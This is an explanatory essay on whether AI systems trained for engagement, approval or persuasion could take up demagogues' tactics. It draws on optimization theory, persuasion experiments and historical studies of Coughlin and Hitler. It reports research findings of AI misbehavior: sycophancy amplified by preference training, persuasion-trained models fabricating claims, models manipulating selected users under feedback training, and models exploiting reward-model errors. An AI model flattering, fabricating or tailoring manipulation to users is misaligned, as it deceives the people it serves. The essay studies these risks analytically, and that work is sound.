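# Could AI systems optimized for engagement reproduce the persuasive tactics of demagogues?

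## What demagogues do, and what it means to optimize an AI system for engagement

A demagogue is a leader who seeks power by inflaming fear, prejudice and resentment, flattering the audience, and disregarding truth and rules. Political writers have worried about such leaders since classical Athens. Companies train and select AI systems to increase quantities they can measure, such as clicks, favorable ratings or sales. If demagogues' tactics raise those quantities, a system could end up using them even though nobody asked it to. Whether that would happen, and how persuasive such a system would be compared with a human leader, depends on what counts as a demagogic tactic and what the system's makers measure.

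### From leader of the people to flatterer of the people

The word "demagogue" was neutral at first. Ballacci (2025), in *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism*, traces it to fifth-century Athens, where it combined the Greek words for "people" and "lead" and applied to Pericles as much as to Cleon. Athens had no organized parties, so politicians depended on their speeches to win support in the assembly. Much of the later criticism of demagogues comes from Plato. In the *Gorgias*, his Socrates accuses orators of guessing what the crowd likes and gratifying it, and says a true statesman would try to make the citizens better.

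In *Politics*, Aristotle compares the demagogue to a tyrant's flatterer, since each gains great power by pleasing whoever rules. He argues that demagogues arise where the laws are not supreme, because they refer every matter to the assembly and let its decrees override the law. In Book Five, he adds that almost all tyrants had been demagogues who won favor by accusing the notables, such as Dionysius of Syracuse, who rose by denouncing the rich. Alexander Hamilton described the same career in Federalist No. 1 as "commencing demagogues, and ending tyrants," a line quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Civics 101 keep demagogues out of democracy* (2021).

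Modern scholars disagree about what defines a demagogue. Michael Signer, a politics lecturer and Democratic activist who wrote a book on demagogues, listed four traits in a Spokane Public Radio interview, *Democratic Activist Says Donald Trump Fits Demagogue Mold* (2015). He said demagogues pose as a man of the masses, trigger waves of emotion, use that emotion for political benefit, and threaten or break the established rules of governance. Kirkus Reviews' review of his book credits the checklist to an 1838 essay by the novelist James Fenimore Cooper. Signer agreed with the interviewer that these traits need not describe a bad person, since such a leader can do good if the system under attack is truly corrupt.

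In *Dangerous Demagogues and Weaponized Communication*, Mercieca (2019), a scholar of political rhetoric, separates "heroic" from "dangerous" demagogues by whether they let others hold them accountable for what they say and do. She later sorted Donald Trump's rhetoric into six strategies in *A field guide to Trump's dangerous rhetoric*, published in The Conversation. Three draw followers in by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd, saying something while denying having said it, and presenting Trump as the hero of national greatness. The other three set followers against everyone else through personal attacks, threats, and talk of opponents as objects or animals.

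Patricia Roberts-Miller, who studies rhetoric at the University of Texas, defines demagoguery as polarizing propaganda that moves an in-group to hate and scapegoat an out-group, largely by promising certainty and stability. She thinks it is a mistake to define it by motive or emotion. In *Democracy, Demagoguery, and Critical Rhetoric*, Roberts-Miller (2005) objects to an older definition by Charles Lomas, in which the demagogue uses rhetoric with "complete indifference to truth" and mainly for personal gain, because a demagogue can be sincere. Hitler, for example, continued the Holocaust when it would have been shrewder, even militarily, to use the resources elsewhere. In *Characteristics of Demagoguery*, Roberts-Miller (2012) adds that in a climate of demagoguery, people argue about how to punish the out-group and no longer about whether to.

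She also advises looking at demagoguery rather than at demagogues. Her examples in The Experiment's *Q&A with Demagoguery & Democracy author Patricia Roberts-Miller* (2017) include the slave states before the American Civil War, where many public figures spoke this way and no single demagogue led them. If demagoguery is a pattern of speech, a language model can produce it regardless of what the model wants, if anything, whereas it would have no obvious way to do so if demagoguery required a person hungry for power. It therefore makes sense to keep the word "demagogue" for human leaders and to ask only whether AI systems use the tactics.

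### Seven tactics

These accounts overlap enough to form a working checklist. The examples below all come from one imaginary candidate in a valley where water bills have doubled.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Praising the people | "The families of this valley know more about water than any engineer." |
| Blaming an elite | "The water board doubled your bill and bought itself a new office." |
| Blaming an out-group | "We never ran short until the newcomers moved in across the river." |
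| Stirring fear | "Next summer your children will turn the tap and nothing will come out." |
| Flattering the audience | "You worked this out before anyone else did. Few people could have." |
| Disregarding truth | "Half the reservoir is gone already," from a speaker who has never checked the level and does not care |
| Demanding loyalty to a person | "If you're with me, vote my way on Tuesday and don't ask questions." |

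Praise of the people resembles flattery of an audience, but it is directed at a collective and usually includes the claim that the collective should rule. Flattery is aimed at whoever is listening, so a chatbot can use it fully in a private conversation with one user. AI researchers study a closely related behavior called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted.

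The table omits rule-breaking, the trait Signer considers most worrying, because it is conduct rather than persuasion, and a chatbot holds no office to abuse.

Using one of these tactics does not make someone a demagogue. A miner who warns that the shaft will collapse is right to stir fear. According to Ballacci, Aristotle held that emotion helps an audience judge when it bears on the matter under discussion, and becomes manipulation when it has no connection to it. Roberts-Miller objects on political grounds to any looser standard, because emotional and populist speech is often what excluded groups have available, and a definition that condemned it would condemn nearly every social movement. So a finding that a system "became more demagogic" means little unless we know which tactics in the table increased and whether the fear had a basis.

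### Populism, identity appeals and elite cues

Most of the experiments test populism, which is related to demagoguery. Ballacci distinguishes three schools of research on populism. One treats it as a set of ideas built on a division between a pure people and a corrupt elite, another as a style of speech and performance, and the third as a strategy for gaining power through a direct tie between leader and followers. Experimenters can most easily put the ideas into a text, so "populist rhetoric" here means speech that sets a good, united people against a corrupt elite. Researchers can separately vary its two parts, people-centrism (praising ordinary people and claiming that they should rule) and anti-elitism (blaming a corrupt or self-serving elite).

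That covers the top two rows of the table. A populist can tell the truth, blame no minority and ask for no personal devotion. Demagoguery can also exist without populism, as Roberts-Miller says. An experiment that tests whether populist rhetoric persuades people therefore does not show whether scapegoating, fear and fabrication do, whatever its result.

The difference between identity appeals and elite cues is important when the speaker is a machine. An identity appeal persuades by drawing attention to the audience's group membership or to a threat to the group, as in "They are coming for farmers like us." An elite cue is information that a known leader or party supports or opposes something, as in "Senator Hale is against the bill." Followers may adopt that position without further argument. Anyone can make an identity appeal, but an elite cue gets all its force from the leader or party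 it names, so the example above would not sway people who had never heard of the senator. Aristotle thought the speaker's character was the most powerful means of persuasion, ahead of argument and emotion. If he was right about demagogues, a machine that copied their words would reproduce only the smaller part of what makes them persuasive.

### How training makes some kinds of writing more common

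Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of writing. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. The model can then imitate a campaign speech because its training text contains many of them, but this stage of training doesn't push it toward speeches that win votes.

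Further training can push a model toward engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used one of the simplest methods. They had the model generate pairs of competing campaign statements from each political candidate's biography. A simulated audience, made up of language models playing 20 voter personas, then chose between the two statements in each pair. The researchers discarded the loser and trained the model to make the winner more probable. Formally, they minimized the average of −log π(*m* | *a*), where *a* is the biography, *m* is the winning statement together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π(*m* | *a*) is the probability the model gives to *m* given *a*. This quantity falls as that probability rises. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict the voters' stated reasons, so that it could learn which parts of a statement had appealed to them.

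The formula contains no term for truth or populism. Whatever traits the winning statements tend to share become more common, and this tendency is called optimization pressure.

Consulting an audience about every draft is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from past judgments to predict how well an output will score. The reward model can grade millions of new outputs, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce highly graded ones. These grades only approximate what the original judges would have liked. Selection can also optimize text without any training. For example, a campaign can generate 500 fundraising emails, test them and send the best one without changing the model that wrote them.

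A feed-ranking system, the software that orders posts on a social network, works with existing posts, while a language model writes its own text. The ranking system predicts how likely a user is to click on, answer or linger over each post, and places posts partly on that basis. It can spread a demagogic post only if somebody has written one, although writers who notice which posts are ranked highly may well write more like them. A language model can produce phrasings that no one has posted and fit them to a single reader. Studies of feeds are therefore decent evidence about what audiences respond to, but weaker evidence about what a model would learn to write.

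### Four objectives that people confuse

An AI system's objective is the quantity its makers train or select it to increase. People who describe AI as "optimized for engagement" often conflate four objectives.

Engagement is measured activity, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies, time spent and return visits. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one unless someone weights them differently.

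User approval is a judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a rater's choice between two answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, warns that when raters reward affirmation, models come to treat supporting a person and endorsing that person's beliefs as the same thing.

Only people who turn up to vote choose between the candidates, so a campaign can gain votes without changing anyone's opinion. It can do this through mobilization, which means getting people who already agree with it to act.

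Researchers measure change in belief by comparing what people think before and after a message. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with the receiver's change in belief as the only reward, and the trained models fabricated more.

Engagement, approval and persuasion are different goals, and a tactic can help with one and hurt another. Suppose the valley candidate posts the line about the newcomers across the river, and half the comments come from people who are appalled. Engagement rises, but votes may fall. Flattery seems likely to win approval, but it may not persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, found no association between sycophancy and change of opinion, though the evidence is only suggestive because flattery was not randomly assigned. Training on preferences doesn't guarantee persuasion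 either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a first stage of training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change, but a further stage of preference optimization produced no additional increase on average.

The label "engagement" can also be misleading. El and Zou report gains in engagement for their social media task, but they measured which of two posts simulated readers preferred, which is closer to approval than to clicks or time spent.

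### Four claims that have to hold together

The fear that AI systems will talk like demagogues, and succeed at it, rests on four claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and whether a claim is true may depend on the objective the system is optimized for.

1. The tactic raises the score. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, bear on this for votes and beliefs. Studies of social media ranking bear on it for engagement. The history of actual demagogues shows whether the tactics paid off for humans, with words and speaker bundled together.
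2. Training finds the tactic. Something that would score well can stay rare if the model hardly ever produces it, since there is then nothing to reinforce, or if other training suppresses it. Theory can say when to expect this. Training experiments and the record of deployed chatbots can show whether it happens.
3. The tactic still works without a human leader behind it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on leaders' cues, and from trials in which people know that they are dealing with an AI.
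4. The effect is large enough to matter. Randomized trials of AI persuasion give the size for machines. For a human yardstick there are trials of campaign contact, and natural experiments, which exploit accidents of history or geography that exposed some people to a demagogue and spared others.

How separate the claims are depends on who scores the system's output. If the system learns from the reactions of real people who know they are talking to a machine, a tactic that needs a human leader behind it will score badly, and the system won't learn it. That protection disappears when a simulated audience does the scoring, because its reactions may not match those of real people facing a machine. It also disappears when a politician delivers the text under his own name, because he is then the leader the tactic needs.

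## Why an objective could favor demagogic tactics: the theoretical argument

Suppose a language model drafts posts for a political candidate, and one draft in ten blames newcomers. Training could make such drafts more or less common, depending on how well they score and how strongly it favors high-scoring drafts. A short formula combines these two factors.

### How selection changes the share of a tactic

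Developers rarely train a model to maximize reward without limit. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, unrestrained training can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original version. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then tries to maximize

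average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where β is the price of drifting. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. As β approaches zero, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs among those it could already write.

To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one draft to another. At the optimum no such move can help, which means that *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every draft *y*. Here *r*(*y*) is the draft's reward, π₀(*y*) its old probability and π(*y*) its new one. Rearranging gives

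π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Each draft's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in full with a Lagrange multiplier, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a shorter derivation without calculus. Physicists have long known the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

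Now sort the drafts into those that blame the newcomers and those that don't. Assume that all the blaming drafts earn the same reward, and that all the others earn exactly *d* less. If the blaming drafts start at share *p*, the formula multiplies their weight by exp(*d*/β) relative to the rest. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives

new share = *p* · exp(*d*/β) / (*p* · exp(*d*/β) + 1 − *p*).

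| Reward advantage *d*/β | New share if the tactic starts at 10% | New share if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 69% | 2% |

The result is 69% whether the developer hoped for it or never thought about out-groups. The right-hand column shows that a rewarded tactic can stay rare if the model almost never used it to begin with. The same advantage raises its share to only 2%, and a tactic that starts at zero stays at zero.

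A slight preference can have a large effect if β is small. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, a draft that scores *d* higher than another wins their comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)). If judges prefer the blaming draft 55% of the time, *d* is about 0.2. If β is 0.1, *d*/β is about 2, and the tactic's share rises from 10% to 45%.

The weak point is the assumption that all outputs in a group earn the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the result without it, for models trained on human preferences through a reward model. That version compares each group's average of exp(*r*/β), which a few outputs with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose 99 of every 100 blaming drafts score 1 point below non-blaming drafts, and the hundredth scores 6 points above them. Although blaming drafts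 score lower on average, only gentle training (β = 3) reduces their share, from 10% to 8%. More aggressive training (β = 1) raises it to 33%. If demagogic posts usually do poorly but occasionally go viral, which seems plausible, gentle training would discourage them, while aggressive training would make them more common.

So the sign and size of *d* have to be measured, and they can differ from one prompt to the next. Shapira and colleagues measured them for sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On most prompts, correction scored higher, and selecting harder for reward made the model less sycophantic.

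Developers could correct for this by subtracting exactly *d* from the reward of every output that uses the tactic, which by the same mathematics would return the tactic's share to where it started. But they would need a reliable detector, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against a noisy one may learn to exploit its mistakes. Agreement is hard to detect when a reply conveys it through selective framing, and scapegoating by insinuation would probably be no easier.

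Such a penalty also does not remove the original 10%. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies imitating internet data as the simplest way a language model could become manipulative. This imitation requires no reward.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A campaign that drafts 500 fundraising emails and sends only the best one gets much of this effect without training anything. Researchers call this best-of-*n* selection, where *n* is the number of drafts. Suppose the campaign picks from 12 drafts, and each has a 10% chance of blaming the newcomers. If drafts that blame the newcomers always win, the campaign will send one whenever at least one of the 12 does so, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%. If they always lose, the campaign will send one only when all 12 drafts blame the newcomers, about once in a trillion tries.

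Picking the best of *n* drafts can make any given draft at most *n* times as likely as before. With 12 drafts, a tactic that starts at 0.1% reaches only 1.2%, even if it always wins. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the selected draft beats a fresh draft from the same model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 92% for 12 drafts. Training the model on the winners and repeating the process can make a tactic more than *n* times as likely. In El and Zou's procedure, which keeps the better of two campaign statements, a tactic that always won would go from 10% to 19% in one round if the model learned to match the winners exactly. Three more rounds would take it to 81%.

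*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-*n* selection in live political conversations. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the user's belief, generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 points for models that commercial developers had already trained heavily. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' replies varied less, which left less to select from. That explanation fits the theory, since selection can amplify only existing differences. Factual claims became more common in the open-source models' replies, so the winning tactic need not be demagogic.

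### Populism as a campaign gamble

Politicians also choose tactics by how much they gain from them, and most use populist rhetoric sparingly. *When Do Politicians Use Populist Rhetoric?* (Dai and Kustov, 2021) explains this with a model of a two-candidate race. Each candidate divides a fixed amount of effort between conventional campaigning, which attracts undecided voters with diminishing returns, and populist campaigning, which puts off some of both candidates' supporters. The model assumes that populist campaigning puts off a larger fraction of the opponent's supporters than of the candidate's own, and that both candidates want to win by as large a margin as possible.

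Suppose a leader has 45% of the electorate and a challenger has 35%, and whoever gives a populist speech loses 2% of his supporters while his opponent loses 3%. If the leader gives the speech, he loses 0.9 points and the challenger loses 1.05, a net gain of 0.15 for the leader. If the challenger gives it, he loses 0.7 points and the leader loses 1.35, a net gain of 0.65 for the challenger. The candidate who is behind has fewer supporters to offend and more opposing ones to discourage, so he uses more populist rhetoric.

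That arithmetic involves no luck, but campaigning is a gamble because nobody knows beforehand how voters will react. Kustov and Dai (2026), in *What Is Populism Actually Good For*, compare a trailing candidate to a football team that throws long passes late in a game it is losing. A candidate sure to finish with 45% of the vote will lose. If a riskier campaign gives him an even chance of 52% or 36%, his average result drops to 44%, but he wins half the time.

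Strong optimization similarly favors risky messages, as the example of the viral drafts showed. The candidate bears the consequences when a speech backfires, but a system that tests its drafts on a reward model or a simulated audience can discard the failures before any voter reads them.

Dai and Kustov tested their account on American presidential campaign speeches from 1952 to 2016. They trained a classifier to find populist passages and compared the results with monthly polls. Speeches by candidates who were not leading were almost twice as likely to contain populist rhetoric, and the pattern held when they excluded Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. But the 3,436 speeches in the main test come from a few dozen campaigns, so they are far from independent. When Dai and Kustov grouped them by candidate and month, leaving 189 observations, the difference was in the same direction but was no longer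 statistically significant.

Other research fits the gamble less well. In Populism Observer's *Interview #57 — The strategic use of Populism* (2022), Magdalena Breyer says that parties are substantially more populist in opposition, as the theory predicts, but that mainstream parties that lose votes don't really become more so. Gennaro, Lecce and Morelli, in *Intertemporal Evidence on the Strategy of Populism*, found that Trump used more populist rhetoric in swing states and economically insecure places. *Intertemporal evidence on the strategy of populism in the United States*, which covers congressional candidates' websites in 2018 and 2020, adds outsider status and close races to the explanation, though a close race is not the same as a losing one. In *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (2026), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model rhetoric as a signal of what a politician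 really wants, and less popular types try to pass for more popular ones, which is close to the opposite of gambling.

These accounts disagree about which candidates benefit from populist rhetoric, but in all of them the benefit depends on who is speaking and to whom. So populist rhetoric has no single *d*, even when the objective is fixed at votes. The same campaign software could learn to use it for a challenger and avoid it for the front-runner.

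### What cheaper persuasion does to the persuader's aims

So far the objective has stayed fixed while the tactics changed. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks how cheap persuasion, including by AI, would change the objective, which here is what a ruling elite wants the public to believe.

In his model, an elite chooses between two policies in every period. Chance determines which one it prefers, and it can't enact either without majority support. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Otherwise, opinion stays the same from one period to the next. Suppose the valley's council favors a dam this year but may not next year. If 80% of residents support the dam, a council that changes its mind has to shift opinion by about 30 points. If residents are evenly split, the council can win a majority for either choice at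 almost no cost.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or pushes it toward an even split, even when the public already agrees with the elite. A divided public protects the elite in case it later changes its mind. When persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite pushes opinion further toward an even split in each period.

When Kunievsky adds a second elite with opposite preferences and the two take turns in power, the rival can easily recapture a divided public. The elite in power may therefore prefer what he calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that the rival wouldn't find it worth overturning. Suppose that winning a policy is worth 9 units and that shifting opinion by *x* points costs *x*²/100 units. A 30-point shift then costs exactly 9, so 80% support is safe. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the rival would be willing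 to shift opinion by up to 60 points, and since nobody can have more than 100% support, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, too, the elites may preserve consensus when costs are high, while opinion converges on an even split when costs are low.

The model's relevance to demagogues is limited. "Polarization" here means that opinion is evenly divided, not that people are hostile, so residents who split evenly over a dam count as maximally polarized even if they disagree amicably. Kunievsky does not specify the elite's methods, so his result would hold for honest arguments as well as for scapegoating. His elite also gains nothing from popularity beyond the bare majority it needs, whereas a demagogue wants as many devoted followers as possible. Still, people choose what a persuasive system maximizes, and the model gives one reason their choice might change as the system improves.

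### A crowd and a single user

The comparison with demagogues is weaker because a chatbot can tailor its message to each person. A demagogue speaking to a crowd needs a theme that thousands of people share, such as a common enemy. A chatbot can tell a resident who wants a dam that he is right, then tell his neighbor who opposes it that she is right too. Shapira and colleagues point out that human raters can reward agreement on both sides of the same issue. A chatbot trained on such ratings might learn to flatter users without invoking an out-group.

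However, private conversation also removes a constraint on demagogues. In Dai and Kustov's model, populist rhetoric hurts a candidate because the people it offends hear it too. A system that knows its users can avoid using it with those people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 like to hear outsiders blamed (*d*/β = 3) and 900 dislike it (*d*/β = −1). If the system can tell the two groups apart, training raises the tactic's share from 10% to 69% for the first group and cuts it to 4% for the second. The overall share is still about 10%, so an auditor who checked only the average would see almost no change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides some experimental support for this concern, reporting that training on simulated user feedback can produce harmful, targeted behavior.

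How much a system gains from tailoring its messages to each user depends on its objective. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models personal information about users, the persuasive effect grew by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. This gives little support to the idea that AI will persuade people by finding each person's private fears, but it leaves open whether tailoring has a larger effect on approval or time spent than on persuasion. AI systems and human politicians also differ only in degree here, since Trump seems to have adjusted his rhetoric to the local audience.

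Users may also tire of a tactic, or leave. Similarly, populist leaders' initial popularity tends to fade when their quick fixes don't materialize, according to *Good to Know* (Kustov and Dai, 2025). In the formula, boredom lowers *d* only if the objective covers a long enough period to measure it. A thumbs-up on a single reply leaves out the irritation that sets in after six weeks of flattery, but a count of return visits over several months would reflect it. Departures can also mislead a developer who looks only at average ratings. If flattery delights 300 users and drives 700 away, the average rating among those who remain goes up while total use falls sharply.

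Plenty of AI-written text still goes to crowds. A campaign speech or a public post has to work on many people at once, and its author can't hide it from those it offends. El and Zou's 20 simulated voters all read the same pair of statements, so a statement could win reliably only by appealing to many of them, and naming a shared enemy is one way to do that. Crowds also help with mobilization, because people who hear a speech together learn that others share their anger, which they can't learn from a chatbot that flatters each of them separately.

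## Natural experiments on historical demagogues

A demagogue's rise doesn't by itself show that his speeches persuaded people, because speakers go where they expect to do well and people tune in to broadcasters they already like. Hitler, for example, gave hundreds of speeches while the Nazi vote grew more than tenfold, and many historians have concluded that the speeches worked. Natural experiments can better isolate the effect of speeches by studying cases where chance determined who heard the speaker.

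### How to isolate a speaker's effect

Natural experiments on radio usually rely on terrain. Over flat ground, a signal weakens with the square of the distance from the transmitter, and hills weaken it further. Researchers use engineering software to calculate the signal each place received and the signal it would have received on flat land. They then compare places that would have received the same signal on flat land. If two counties are equally far from a station and one lies behind a ridge, the ridge is probably the only reason fewer people there heard the program.

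To estimate the effect of speeches, researchers compare changes over time in places the speaker visited and places he didn't. Suppose a party's vote share rises from 10% to 18% in the towns its leader visited and from 8% to 15% in similar towns he skipped. The estimated effect of the visits is 1 percentage point, the difference between a gain of 8 points and a gain of 7. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the party's vote share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the visits.

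Either method gives the change in a whole district's vote, although many residents never heard the speaker. Economists often convert this change into a persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who changed their behavior because of it:

persuasion rate = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀).

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the shares of people who vote as the speaker wants in places with strong and weak signals, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares who listen in those places, and *y*₀ is the share who would vote that way with no broadcast.

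Suppose 50% of voters on the open side of a valley listen to a candidate's program, compared with 10% behind the ridge. He wins 30% of the vote on the open side and 22% behind the ridge. Dividing the 8-point gap in votes by the 40-point gap in listening gives 20 extra votes for every 100 extra listeners. If 20 of those 100 would have voted for him anyway, he persuaded 20 of the remaining 80, a rate of 25%.

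*Persuasion*, a review by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), is the usual reference for this measure, but a later paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, concludes that the standard formula often overstates the true causal rate. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, develop refined versions for before-and-after comparisons. Gossip can also inflate the rate, because if listeners convert their neighbors by repeating what they heard, the formula counts those neighbors as if they had been listening.

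### Father Coughlin against Roosevelt

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Great Depression began. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. He blamed bankers and communists for the suffering of ordinary Americans, and by the end of the decade he was openly attacking Jews. He changed his slogan from "Roosevelt or Ruin" in 1933 to "Roosevelt and Ruin" by 1936, when he helped found the Union Party, which ran William Lemke for president against Franklin Roosevelt.

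Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used the terrain method to estimate how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. In 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 57%. An earlier version in Wang's dissertation, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), explains why the result probably isn't due to where the stations were. Coughlin's transmitters had changed little since 1933, when he supported Roosevelt, so he can't have picked them to reach Roosevelt's opponents. Radio stations that didn't carry his program had no comparable effect.

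The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Wang compared pairs of neighboring counties and got estimates from 1.0 to 2.1 points. Adding the South lowered the estimate to 1.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

Coughlin was better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning votes for his own candidate, Lemke. In a county with an average share of Catholics, nearly all the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon, and hardly any to Lemke. In the quarter of counties with the most Catholics, Roosevelt lost about 3.4 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.3 elsewhere, and most of the additional votes he lost went to Lemke. County totals can't prove that the Catholics themselves switched, but the pattern suggests that listeners followed Coughlin to an obscure third party mainly where they shared his religion. Turnout barely changed,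 so Coughlin seems to have changed people's votes rather than mobilized new voters.

To calculate the persuasion rate, Wang needed to know how many more people listened where the signal was stronger. A Gallup poll suggested that listenership rose 12.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of signal strength. Roosevelt lost 2.4 points of the vote for the same increase, or about 20 votes per 100 additional listeners. Wang estimated that 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt without the broadcasts, so the persuasion rate is 20 out of 70.7, or 28%. It rises to 38% in the most Catholic counties.

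The 28% persuasion rate has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 46%. Poll respondents had to recall in April 1938 whether they had listened before the 1936 election, and the poll identified only their state, not their county. The 70.7% is also hard to believe, because Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties. At 2.4 points per standard deviation, a gap of 12 points would require a signal about five standard deviations weaker. That would mean about 60 points fewer listeners, but only about 30% of people listened at all. A figure below 70.7% would raise the persuasion rate slightly, so this problem isn't a reason to doubt Coughlin's influence.

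A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1936 was associated with a vote share about 3 points lower for Roosevelt in both 1940 and 1944. The 1944 result is better evidence that the effect lasted, since Coughlin kept broadcasting until 1940. The effect on Democratic candidates shrank sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, which suggests that much of what listeners had absorbed was hostility to Roosevelt himself.

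Wang also found that cities where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund in 1940. The same signal strength did not predict where a similar organization, the Friends of New Germany, had branches in 1934, before Coughlin became openly antisemitic. War bond sales in 1944 were also lower where the signal was stronger.

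### Hitler's speeches and the Hamburg marches

If oratory alone could sway a country, Hitler's campaigns should provide evidence of it. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and March 1933, he made 455 public appearances. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, including repeat visits.

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) compared changes in the vote in counties within 10 kilometers of a Hitler appearance with changes elsewhere. Hitler's campaign favored populous places and, from 1932, places near an airfield, so they matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had seemed about as likely to get a visit. They also accounted for speeches by Joseph Goebbels and excluded the areas immediately around the visited counties.

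Most estimated effects were within 1 percentage point of zero. For July 1932, when the Nazi vote doubled, the estimate was negative. In 1930, turnout fell by 2.4 points around Hitler's appearances, apparently at the expense of the Communists. Selb and Munzert think Nazi violence may have frightened opponents into staying home, which would be an effect of the visit rather than the speech.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and made no public appearances. Hitler used an airplane for the first time and spoke at 21 events across the country. He gained an estimated 1 to 2 percentage points in areas near the events, according to *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a Hertie School press release about the research, but he still lost the runoff by about 16 points.

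One common objection to comparing visited and unvisited places is that earlier visits may still have been influencing voters. If a speech in 1929 had already won over everyone in town who could be won over, a speech in 1932 would appear to have no effect. Selb and Munzert dropped places that Hitler had visited in the preceding election period and got similar, though less precise, results. They couldn't repeat this check for the runoff, because he had already visited all but one of the 21 venues.

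The other objection is that the comparison counties may also have been exposed to the speeches, because people travel to hear a speaker, talk about him afterward and read about him in the newspaper. Selb and Munzert varied the distances they used, from 5 to 50 kilometers, and found that any local gain in 1930 faded farther from the venue. They also argue that a hostile and fragmented press limited how far the message could travel. That is reasonable, but no choice of distance could capture the effect of a speech that inspired party organizers all over Germany. Their method measures what a visit added locally to everything else the Nazis were doing.

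A speech can also persuade many of its listeners while barely changing the county's vote. Suppose 10% of local voters attend a rally, and half of them would have voted Nazi anyway. If the speech converts a quarter of the other attendees, the county's Nazi vote rises by only 1.25 points, barely more than the usual scatter in Selb and Munzert's estimates. Their results are good evidence that Hitler's appearances weren't responsible for the Nazi surge, but they don't show that he failed to persuade his audiences.

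A study of Nazi marches found a larger effect. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) examined two marches through Hamburg in April 1932, which involved about 13,000 people. They used police records to trace the routes and compared 622 voting precincts over six elections. The Nazi vote rose almost 2 points more along the routes than in the least exposed areas. The marches also polarized the city, increasing the number of strongly Nazi precincts while driving voters away where the party was weak.

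To trace indirect spread in Hamburg, the researchers used the timing of deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic, reasoning that neighborhoods with similar timing had probably been in close contact. Support for the Nazis later spread between the same neighborhoods, and this accounted for up to half of the marches' total effect. These neighborhoods might also have shared employers or social class, so some of their votes may have shifted together for those reasons rather than through contact. Still, if the influence of speeches spread in the same way, Selb and Munzert would have underestimated it.

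The marches are weak evidence about demagogic language, though. Residents saw thousands of Nazis walking past in formation, and may have responded more to the party's apparent strength than to anything it said.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

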